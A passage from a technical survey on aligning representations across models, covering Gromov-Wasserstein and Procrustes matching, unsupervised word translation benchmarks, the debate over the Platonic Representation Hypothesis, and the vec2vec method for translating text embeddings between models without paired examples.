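Suppose the search for cat, dog and car starts at the runner-up, with cat at p and dog at r. Step 2 computes the mismatch from moving cat to r, assuming that dog stays there. Both animals would then be at the same point, so the computed mismatch is high. It is also high for moving dog to p, for the same reason. Step 3 therefore returns the same pairing, and the algorithm stops at a mismatch of 1.29 although a pairing with a mismatch of 0.09 exists. The usual remedy is to run the search from many starting points and keep the pairing with the lowest mismatch.

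In *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026) mapped these traps for two three-dimensional models of a person, one with raised arms and one running. From 500 random starts, their solver reached 25 different solutions, most of which mixed up body parts. The correct alignment fit best and was reached from more starts than any other. This isn't guaranteed in general, but restarts also provide the warning sign described earlier, because they show whether very different pairings fit almost equally well.

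Another remedy is to start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it gradually, so that the search settles the coarse structure before the details. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes a test of matching gene activity measurements to DNA accessibility measurements in single cells. Some runs consistently swapped two cell lines. Gradually lowering $\lambda$ removed almost all the variation among 20 runs. The two cell lines were presumably nearly, but not exactly, interchangeable, since no search over distances alone can resolve an exact symmetry.

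### Faster and learned solvers

The main advance of 2026 was to search for a linear map between two feature spaces as well as a coupling. Houry and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of distances including ordinary Euclidean ones, the Gromov-Wasserstein problem is equivalent to choosing such a map and then solving an ordinary transport problem. Their solver alternates between the map and the coupling. It never stores the full $n \times n$ table, so memory grows in proportion to $n$, and the time per step grows as $n^2$. When $\lambda$ is small, the older algorithm can oscillate between couplings forever, but for this class of distances they proved that the objective falls at every step.

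On a laptop with a small graphics card, the standard entropic solver took 426 seconds to match two hand shapes of 10,000 points each, while a coarse-to-fine version of the new solver took 5 seconds. The standard solver ran out of memory at 25,000 points, but the new one matched bodies of 177,000 points in about six minutes. These benchmarks all used three-dimensional shapes, so they don't show how well the solver handles embeddings with several hundred dimensions. The new solver is also still a local search, so it can stop at a wrong answer.

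A learned solver moves much of the computation into training. Maiorca's thesis describes two small networks that place the items of both structures in a common space. Training adjusts them until ordinary transport in that space yields a coupling with low Gromov-Wasserstein cost. After that, matching new items takes only one run of Sinkhorn iterations. One test matched a vision model's embeddings of photographs to a rotated copy of the same embeddings, which is the easiest possible case because all the distances agree exactly. After 12 seconds of training on 200 unpaired samples, the solver matched up to 45,000 items with more than 99% accuracy, where a match was correct if it had the right class. The standard solver was just as accurate but ran out of memory above 25,000 items. In a harder test, where one side came from the original images and the other from rescaled versions, the learned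 solver did better than the standard one.

*Min Generalized Sliced Gromov Wasserstein* (2026) avoids most of the search by assigning each item a single number and pairing the items in sorted order. The method learns the functions that produce the numbers, and a variant reuses them for new pairs of structures. *Graph Matching Relaxations and Amortization for Supervised Graph Prediction* (2026) uses a learned matcher instead of solving each matching problem separately, to train networks that predict molecules and other graphs.

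### Learning a map instead

The other approach works with the vectors themselves. Suppose first that we know some pairs. Let the columns of $A$ be vectors from one space and the columns of $B$ their counterparts in the other. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection $W$ that brings them closest:

$$\min_{W^\top W = I} \|WA - B\|_F^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The solution takes one standard computation. Write $BA^\top$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition, and set $W = UV^\top$. Because rotations and reflections preserve distances, the map can only turn or flip the structure as a whole.

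The map is easy to compute from a correct pairing, and once we have a correct map, we can pair each item with its nearest neighbour in the other space. If we have neither, we can guess one and alternate. We translate every word with the current map, keep the most reliable pairs, solve the Procrustes problem for those pairs, and repeat. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues showed in 2017 that 25 known word pairs were enough to start this loop. From a random start, it gets stuck at a poor solution, and the methods of 2017 and 2018 differ mainly in how they find a first guess.

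Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, receives a vector and estimates the probability that it is a mapped source word $Wx_i$ and not a real target word $y_j$. Its training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\text{source} \mid Wx_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(\text{target} \mid y_j).$$

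Training adjusts $W$ to minimise the same expression with "source" and "target" exchanged, while keeping $W$ close to a rotation. When the discriminator can no longer tell the two clouds apart, they overlap. This process never compares a word with its translation. Conneau and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which aligned the clouds by their means and main directions of spread and then chose the sign of each axis, but it failed. They suggest that adversarial training did better because it can use the whole shape of the cloud.

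For the refinement loop, they used only the most frequent words and kept only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each word is the other's closest match. They also corrected for hubs, which are vectors that lie close to a great many others in high-dimensional spaces and so turn up as the answer to too many queries. Their corrected similarity is

$$\text{CSLS}(Wx, y) = 2\cos(Wx, y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y),$$

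where $r_T(Wx)$ is the average similarity of the mapped word to its ten nearest target words, and $r_S(y)$ is the average similarity of the target word to its ten nearest mapped source words. A word that is close to everything loses its advantage.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, started from relations instead. For each word, they sorted its similarities to all other words in its language from highest to lowest. The sorted list contains only numbers, so it can be compared directly with a list from another language. The list for "two" looks more like the list for Italian "due" than like the list for "cane" (dog). The first round of the toy example compared items in a similar but cruder way, by their total distances.

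For English and Italian, this first guess was right for only 0.52% of words, but that was better than chance and good enough to start a modified refinement loop. Artetxe and colleagues made the loop randomly ignore most candidate pairs at first, which helps it escape poor solutions, and ignore fewer as it progressed. Accuracy was essentially zero without the sorted lists, and it also fell to zero without the correction for hubs.

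A third option is to optimise the map and the pairing together, as *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) does. The paper reports that a rival method by Hoshen and Wolf had to try hundreds of starting points to find a good one.

### Translating words without a dictionary

Word translation makes a good test because dictionaries provide the right answers. Researchers train word embeddings separately in each language, match them without any pairs, and count how often the top-ranked translation of a word is correct. Conneau and colleagues used 300-dimensional embeddings trained on Wikipedia, with 1,500 test words and 200,000 candidate translations for each language pair. The table gives the percentage of correct translations from English:

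| Method | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes with 5,000 known words | 81.4 | 81.1 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial training alone | 75.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| Adversarial training and refinement | 81.7 | 82.3 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | 81.7 | 81.3 | 71.9 | 45.1 | – |

For three European languages, matching without pairs worked as well as matching with 5,000 of them. A random guess among 200,000 words would almost never be right, so these structures agree closely. The Gromov-Wasserstein method took Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola an average of 37 minutes per language pair, compared with 957 minutes for the adversarial method on the same machine. They also found that the objective closely tracked translation accuracy during the search.

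Identical words don't seem to have inflated the benchmark scores, although *Comparable Corpora* (2025) points out that many of the benchmark's pairs consist of the same word in both languages. In a separate test between English and Spanish, *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) found that the adversarial method correctly translated 46% of words with the same spelling and meaning in both languages, and 62% of words with no such counterpart.

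The training text is a better reason for caution. Wikipedia covers many of the same subjects in every language, which makes the structures more alike. Artetxe and colleagues therefore tested the methods on embeddings from general web pages and news:

| Method | Italian | German | Finnish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method with a 5,000-word dictionary | 45.3 | 44.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
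| Adversarial training and refinement, best of 10 runs | 45.4 | 47.3 | 1.6 | 36.2 |
| Sorted similarities and refinement, average of 10 runs | 48.1 | 48.2 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | 49.2 | 46.5 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

The adversarial figures overstate how well the method usually works because they come from the best run. Only three of ten runs got more than 5% of the Italian words right, and none did for Finnish. The method of Artetxe and colleagues succeeded in every run. Gromov-Wasserstein needed the two similarity tables to be brought to the same range first. Without that step, its Spanish result was 12.5%.

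*Learning aligned embeddings for semi-supervised word translation using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) reports poor results for Gromov-Wasserstein in its own tests and suggests that the coupling that best aligns two vocabularies as a whole may not be the correct one. This can happen, but judging by the tables above, it usually did not for related languages.

### Distant languages, different texts and different algorithms

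Søgaard and colleagues examined the adversarial method on languages that Conneau and colleagues had not tried. For comparison, they also started the refinement loop from words spelled identically in both languages, a cheap source of anchors. The last column below is a measure of how much the two structures differ:

| Languages | No known pairs (%) | Identical words as anchors (%) | Difference $\Delta$ |
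|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

To compute $\Delta$, link each word to its nearest neighbours, which gives a graph for each language. Let $A$ be the table of links and $D$ the diagonal table with each word's number of links. The eigenvalues of $L = D - A$, the graph's Laplacian, summarise its overall shape, and they don't depend on the order of the words. Then add up the squared differences between the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs:

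$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\lambda_{1i} - \lambda_{2i})^2.$$

For each graph, one counts how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach 90% of the sum of all its eigenvalues, and $k$ is the smaller of the two counts. Two graphs with the same structure always have $\Delta = 0$, but so do some graphs with different structures. The measure predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of magnitude 0.89, but over only eight language pairs. Søgaard and colleagues calculated it from small samples of words and their known translations, so this version requires the dictionary that the method is supposed to do without.

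The results for identical words suggest that the zeros were mostly failures of search. With identical words as anchors, the same embeddings gave 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek, so their structures were similar enough to be useful. When the adversarial method was run with different random seeds, its results for Estonian, Finnish and Greek were as good as for Turkish in about one run in ten. Artetxe and colleagues reached 33% for Finnish with no known pairs, though on other embeddings.

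Matching also failed in two experiments with English and Spanish, which are similar languages. In the first, Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on Wikipedia, proceedings of the European Parliament and medical documents. The two languages matched well when both embeddings came from the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when they came from different kinds. In the second, they used Wikipedia for both languages but changed the training algorithm for Spanish from skip-gram, which learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word, to CBOW, which learns to predict the word from its neighbours. When both languages used skip-gram, 82% of translations were correct, but at most 0.13% were correct when Spanish used CBOW. Similarities between the CBOW vectors agreed with human ratings about as well as those between the skip-gram vectors, so the CBOW vectors were not bad in themselves.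 The second failure is more worrying for anyone who wants to compare two neural networks, because networks usually differ in how they were trained.

### Undertrained embeddings

Many of the languages that matched badly with English also have small Wikipedias, so the poor matches could come from differences between the languages or from too little training text. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) tried to separate these causes in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*. They used Procrustes with known pairs, which removes most of the difficulty of the search, so low scores mostly reflect differences between the structures.

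As a control, they aligned English with English. With the same algorithm and enough text, the match was perfect, but this took a million sentences for frequent words and five million for rarer ones, more text than most small Wikipedias contain. With less text, the two sets of embeddings did not fully match, even though both were in English.

Shrinking the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of the Quechua one lowered the mean reciprocal rank for matching English and Spanish from 0.57 to 0.04, slightly below the 0.05 for English and Quechua. A lack of text was enough to make Spanish as hard to match with English as Quechua was.

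The evidence is more mixed for Basque. The gap between the Spanish and Basque scores was 0.291 with full Wikipedias, 0.251 with equal amounts of text, and 0.243 with similar topics. It fell much further, to 0.129, when Vulić and colleagues reduced all words to their dictionary forms, which removes most of the difference in grammar. But the gap narrowed because the Spanish score fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the Basque score stayed about the same. They conclude that differences in performance come mostly from the amount of data and training. That holds for Quechua and Galician, but for Basque the grammar seems to matter at least as much. Some mismatches would remain after any amount of training. For example, Spanish "dedo" covers both fingers and toes, so it has no exact counterpart in English.

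### What has been found since

These results are for simple word vectors, which large language models have since replaced for translation. According to *Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation* (2024), language models outperform every mapping method when the prompt includes some known word pairs. Without any pairs, prompting still lagged behind the mapping methods, especially for languages with little text. To improve on this, the paper's method prompts the model for translations, keeps the ones with the highest confidence, and uses them as examples in the next prompt, much like the older refinement loop. But language models can use spelling and are trained on text in many languages, so their success doesn't show what relations alone can do.

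Procrustes is still used to compare spaces inside newer models. For example, *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) starts from 3,000 known pairs and fits linear maps between a model's representations of the same concepts in different languages. Matching without pairs returned in 2025, when Jha and colleagues learned maps between text encoders of different designs. This is a harder version of the earlier case in which changing the training algorithm ruined the match between English and Spanish. Dar's mini-vec2vec then went back to a linear map and repeated refinement.

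## How similar are the representations of independently trained models?

The methods in the previous section look for a pairing or a map under which two structures agree. If the structures differ too much, the correct pairing won't fit best, and a better search algorithm won't help. This may be why the match between Spanish and English failed when Søgaard and colleagues changed the training algorithm for Spanish. How well we can match concepts between networks therefore depends on how much structure the networks share.

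Researchers usually measure how similar two models' representations are by using known pairs of inputs, as in representational similarity analysis. Both models may get the same photographs, or one may get photographs and the other their captions. If the correct pairing scores no better than a random one, the relations being compared can't be used to find it. But a good score doesn't show that anyone could have found the pairs without already knowing them, because other pairings might score just as high or higher.

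### Two measures and what they ignore

The most common measure of overall agreement is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Subtract the average vector from all of a model's vectors and compute their Gram matrix. Call the result $\bar K$ for one model and $\bar L$ for the other. Then

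$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which ranges from 0 to 1. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space leaves it unchanged, but stretching a space in one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

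Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures something more local. For each item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ closest in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

It ignores the distances to those neighbours, their order, and everything farther away.

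Suppose two models each have a single unit, and represent six things by these values:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | bus | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| **Model B** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 10 | 15 |

With only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the rows, which is 0.88 and mostly reflects the wide gap between animals and vehicles. The overlap depends entirely on $k$. It is 0 at $k=1$, because no item has the same nearest neighbour in both models (the cat's is the dog in A and the horse in B), and 1 at $k=2$, because each item's two nearest neighbours are the other members of its group.

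If we remove the names from model B, we can search for the pairing with the highest CKA. Matching dog with horse and car with bus gives a CKA of 1, although four of the six pairs are wrong. Reversing the whole line, so that every animal is matched with a vehicle, gives 0.98, which is also higher than the correct pairing's 0.88. The high CKA with known pairs therefore did not guarantee that we could recover even the two categories without the names.

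### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could reliably identify corresponding layers in networks that started from different random values. They also found that networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, arguing that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns only from images and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, with the training data corresponding to the shadows.

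Three pressures may push independently trained models towards similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task. Larger models are better at finding the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which further narrows the range of likely representations.

They also show what the models might converge on, using a simplified world made up of discrete events. In this world, every kind of observation is one-to-one: each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner trains by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best representation $f$ for this task satisfies

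$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$. If each makes up 1% of observations and the pair makes up 0.5% of co-occurrences, the ratio is 50, while for unrelated observations it is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Because observations are one-to-one, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. An image model and a text model would therefore end up with the same Gram matrix, apart from a constant that centring removes. In such a world only symmetries could prevent a perfect matching.

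*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects to the reference to Plato. In this argument, the models share a statistic about which observations occur together, and the mathematics describes only such relations, not a reality behind them. The shared statistic would be enough for matching.

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each pair of models, they computed the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours for every pair of layers and kept the highest value. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more similar to each other.

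The highest overlap between images and text was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that real observations aren't one-to-one, because no photograph shows the belief in freedom of speech and a caption omits most of what is in a picture. More detailed captions raised the overlap.

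They chose neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argued that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable for showing that models group similar things together. But Gromov-Wasserstein matching uses all the distances, including the one from the orange to Bill Gates, so neighbour overlap measures only part of what the matching depends on.

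### Calibration against shuffled pairs

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. One reason is that their representations have more dimensions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so any two tables of their similarities look alike. The CKA of two unrelated representations therefore grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, which reached 8 in the 1,024-image test. The other reason is that larger models have more layers to compare. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model offer 384 pairs of layers, and the best of 384 scores is likely to be higher than the best of 100, even if all of them are due to chance.

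Their remedy, null calibration, applies the shuffling test of representational similarity analysis to the best score over all layers. For each shuffle of the captions, they recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the value that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

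A CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a distance based on the Procrustes problem fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They describe the trend in these global measures as largely gone, though a weaker correlation remains. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but they found no such agreement on the distances between close neighbours. As a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, they therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the geometry as a whole.

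Shuffling the pairs removes similarity due to chance, but not similarity due to shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Width may account for part of the similarity between the untrained models, but untrained networks with similar designs also process the same text in similar ways.

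Passing this test is also much easier than finding the correct pairing by search. A calibrated score above zero means the correct pairing did better than about 95% of random ones. With ten items, the other 5% would contain 181,440 pairings, and a matching algorithm could return any of them.

### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the evidence from neighbours as well. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture are the closest 1% of the collection, and some have little to do with it because nothing closer is available. The researchers kept the same 1,024 queries but looked for neighbours in larger and larger collections:

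| Neighbours counted | Overlap with 1,024 items | Overlap with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

They illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car as its nearest neighbour. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the models pick different items even though both are good neighbours.

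An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree even in fine detail. When they counted the closest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed about the same regardless of the collection's size. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Pairs of models that handle the same kind of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop doesn't come from the test becoming harder for any two models as the collection grows. Poor captions don't explain the drop either. With new captions of around 500 words for a million images, the overlap was higher throughout but still fell as the collection grew.

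The link with capability weakened too. Among a million items, better language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with vision models, though the trend returned when the comparison used the closest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models fell below the trend suggested by the older ones. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

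To separate coarse from fine structure, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Measured by representational similarity analysis with a rank correlation, agreement between a vision model and the language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Measured by CKA, it was 83–92%. CKA gave higher figures because each model's three main directions of variation carried 80% of its weight. Keeping only those three directions hardly changed CKA, but it raised the rank correlation between a vision model and a language model from 0.55 to 0.75. Models of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions, so those directions weren't noise.

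The same experiment suggests that the models share more than categories. Within single classes, the agreement between image and text models was 77–85% of that between vision models. The proportion was similar for class averages, where image and text models had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So the models partly agree on how photographs within a class relate to each other, but not enough to give the same ten neighbours out of millions.

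### Agreement on relations or on distances?

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this mixes up whether a measure is local or global with whether it uses distances. They used a global measure that ignores distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. After calibration, this score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs of models. They conclude that models converge globally as well as locally, but on relations and not on distances.

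To test the second half of that claim, they gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the models agree on its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths after scaling each model's distances to a common range. (This $\tau$ sets the strictness of the comparison and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.) The table gives the percentage of the original agreement that remained:

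| $\tau$ | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The result in the last row is not as bad as it looks, because at $\tau = 0.01$ a link whose lengths differ by 5% keeps less than 1% of its weight, and few noisy measurements would match more closely than that. A more informative result is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the comparison became stricter. Larger models are more similar in which items they group together, but their advantage is much less clear for the distances between items.

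The claim about global structure is weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) pointed out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the toy example, these make up four of model A's five links, and the fifth, from horse to car, joins the two groups. In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, so the spanning tree mostly repeats the local measure. The models shared more of the other links than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

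They also examined the evidence against global convergence. The chance level of CKA is highest for the layers whose activity spreads over the most directions, and these need not be the layers where two models agree most. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the best real score does, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues calculated the average rank correlation between CKA and size in four families of language models:

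| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

These figures use the best pair of layers, as Gröger and colleagues did. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers, or only the last ones, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results are also a reason not to rely on any of these trends. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme values before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Two of the four families contain only three model sizes.

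### How far the disagreement goes

Part of the conflict is over what counts as local. Gröger and colleagues call the ten nearest of 1,024 items local, while Koepke and colleagues call the same neighbourhood coarse because it covers 1% of the collection. On the second view, the "local" agreement that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in agreement in larger collections at least partly to the change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it when there are more items. This is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' claim that image and text models agree less at shorter distances.

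Findings differ on how stable the similarity is between models of the same kind. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between pairs of vision models also fell, at a typical rate that would cut it by more than half over that range. It stayed almost constant only between language models that differed only in their random starting point. Some loss of fine agreement therefore seems normal between models with different designs or training, though the loss is far greater between vision and language models.

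The original hypothesis still has defenders. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, although it notes that different measures give inconsistent results. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's originators, for discussing their disagreements, but they don't report his answers. The 2024 paper offers a partial defence by suggesting that two models can align only as far as their inputs contain the same information, so short captions would limit agreement however good the models were. When Koepke and colleagues tested longer captions, alignment improved, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words and a large gap remained.

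The kind of difference that remains also matters for matching. If one model only stretched large distances more than the other, both would order the distances the same way, and an algorithm could compare ranks. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of vision and language models. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift of the distances, allowing any stretching that preserves their order explained a median of about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy. The models order the distances differently, and no common rule for adjusting them would fix that.

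Recovering categories across images and text is therefore more realistic than finding the one caption that belongs to a photograph. Finding the caption may still be possible despite low neighbour overlap, because an algorithm can use an item's relations to the whole collection. The theorems about noisy point clouds allow for weak correlations when there are enough points, but they assume that errors are random and independent. Image and text models seem to differ systematically, and adding items doesn't average out a systematic difference. Categories, too, can be recovered only if their relations to one another are distinctive, unlike those of the animals and vehicles in the toy example.

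Two text models have a better chance, since models with the same kind of input keep much more of their agreement at fine scales. Some of that evidence likely overstates the agreement between independently trained models, because one of the language pairs that Koepke and colleagues tested was two sizes of the same model. To translate text embeddings, Jha and colleagues relied on a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which text models of different designs share enough structure for a network to learn the map between them without any paired examples.

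## Can text embeddings be translated between models without shared examples?

Jha and colleagues call this stronger version the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They conjecture that networks with the same training objective and kind of input converge on a common space, even when their designs and training data differ, and that one can learn to translate between them without any known pairs. A working translator would support the conjecture, but a failed one could mean either that the spaces differ or that the method is poor.

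Their translator, vec2vec, is for the attacker described earlier, who has a stolen database of embeddings and can query a second model, $M_2$. Each stolen vector is $u_i = M_1(d_i)$, where $M_1$ is the unknown model and $d_i$ is the hidden text. The goal is to find a function $F$ that maps $u_i$ close to $M_2(d_i)$, the vector $M_2$ would give the same text.

### How vec2vec works

The translator consists of several small neural networks. Two input adapters, $A_1$ and $A_2$, take vectors from the two models into a shared latent space, an intermediate space that belongs to neither model. A shared network $T$ processes the vectors from both, and two output adapters, $B_1$ and $B_2$, lead back to the original spaces. The translations in the two directions are

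$$F_1(x) = B_2(T(A_1(x))), \qquad F_2(y) = B_1(T(A_2(y))).$$

A vector can also return to its own space, through $R_1(x) = B_1(T(A_1(x)))$ or $R_2(y) = B_2(T(A_2(y)))$.

Because there are no correct translations to train on, Jha and colleagues use four losses, which are penalties that training minimizes.

The adversarial loss works much as it did for word translation. vec2vec applies discriminators to the translations and to the latent space, where vectors from both models should look alike. This makes the two sets of vectors overlap as a whole, but a translator could achieve that while putting medical texts where legal texts belong.

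The reconstruction loss penalises any information lost on the way into the latent space:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R_1(x)-x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|R_2(y)-y\|^2.$$

An adapter that sent every text to the same point would satisfy the latent discriminators perfectly, but nothing could then recover the original vectors.

Cycle-consistency requires that a vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started:

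$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|F_1(F_2(y))-y\|^2.$$

Jha and colleagues describe cycle consistency as a stand-in for known pairs. It is a weak one because it cannot detect any mistake that is reversed on the way back. For example, a translator that swaps texts about cats with texts about cars, then undoes the swap on the return trip, is perfectly cycle-consistent.

The last loss keeps the relations between texts intact. For a batch of $B$ vectors, it penalises changes in their pairwise similarities:

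$$\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(x_i\cdot x_j - F_1(x_i)\cdot F_1(x_j)\right)^2,$$

with a matching term for the other direction. (The formula printed in the paper compares two texts from one collection with two unrelated texts from the other. That would only push all similarities towards an average, so the version above is presumably what they meant.)

A translator that preserved every similarity exactly could only rotate or reflect the cloud of embeddings. The discriminators would then have to determine the right rotation or reflection from the cloud's shape, which is possible only if the shape has no symmetry.

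### Finding one passage among 8,192

Jha and colleagues ran their main test on five text models with 109 to 278 million parameters. GTE, E5 and Stella have the same backbone, meaning they started from the same type of pretrained language model, BERT. GTR started from T5 and Granite from RoBERTa. For each of the ten pairs of models, they trained a translator on a million passages embedded by each model, with no passage embedded by both. They then translated the embeddings of new passages and ranked 8,192 candidates by their similarity to each translation.

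The correct passage came first in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models and the direction of translation. For comparison, the researchers also left the vectors unchanged or paired them by optimal transport, including Gromov-Wasserstein. The transport methods had an easier task, because they were given both models' embeddings of the same 8,192 passages and only had to pair them up. The table shows how often the correct passage came first for five of the 20 directions. Its last two columns come from a test on medical records.

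| From → to | Unchanged | Optimal transport | vec2vec | Medical: unchanged | Medical: vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE → Stella | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GTE → E5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 54 |
| Granite → GTR | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 60 |
| GTE → GTR | 0 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 12 |
| E5 → GTR | 0 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 1 |

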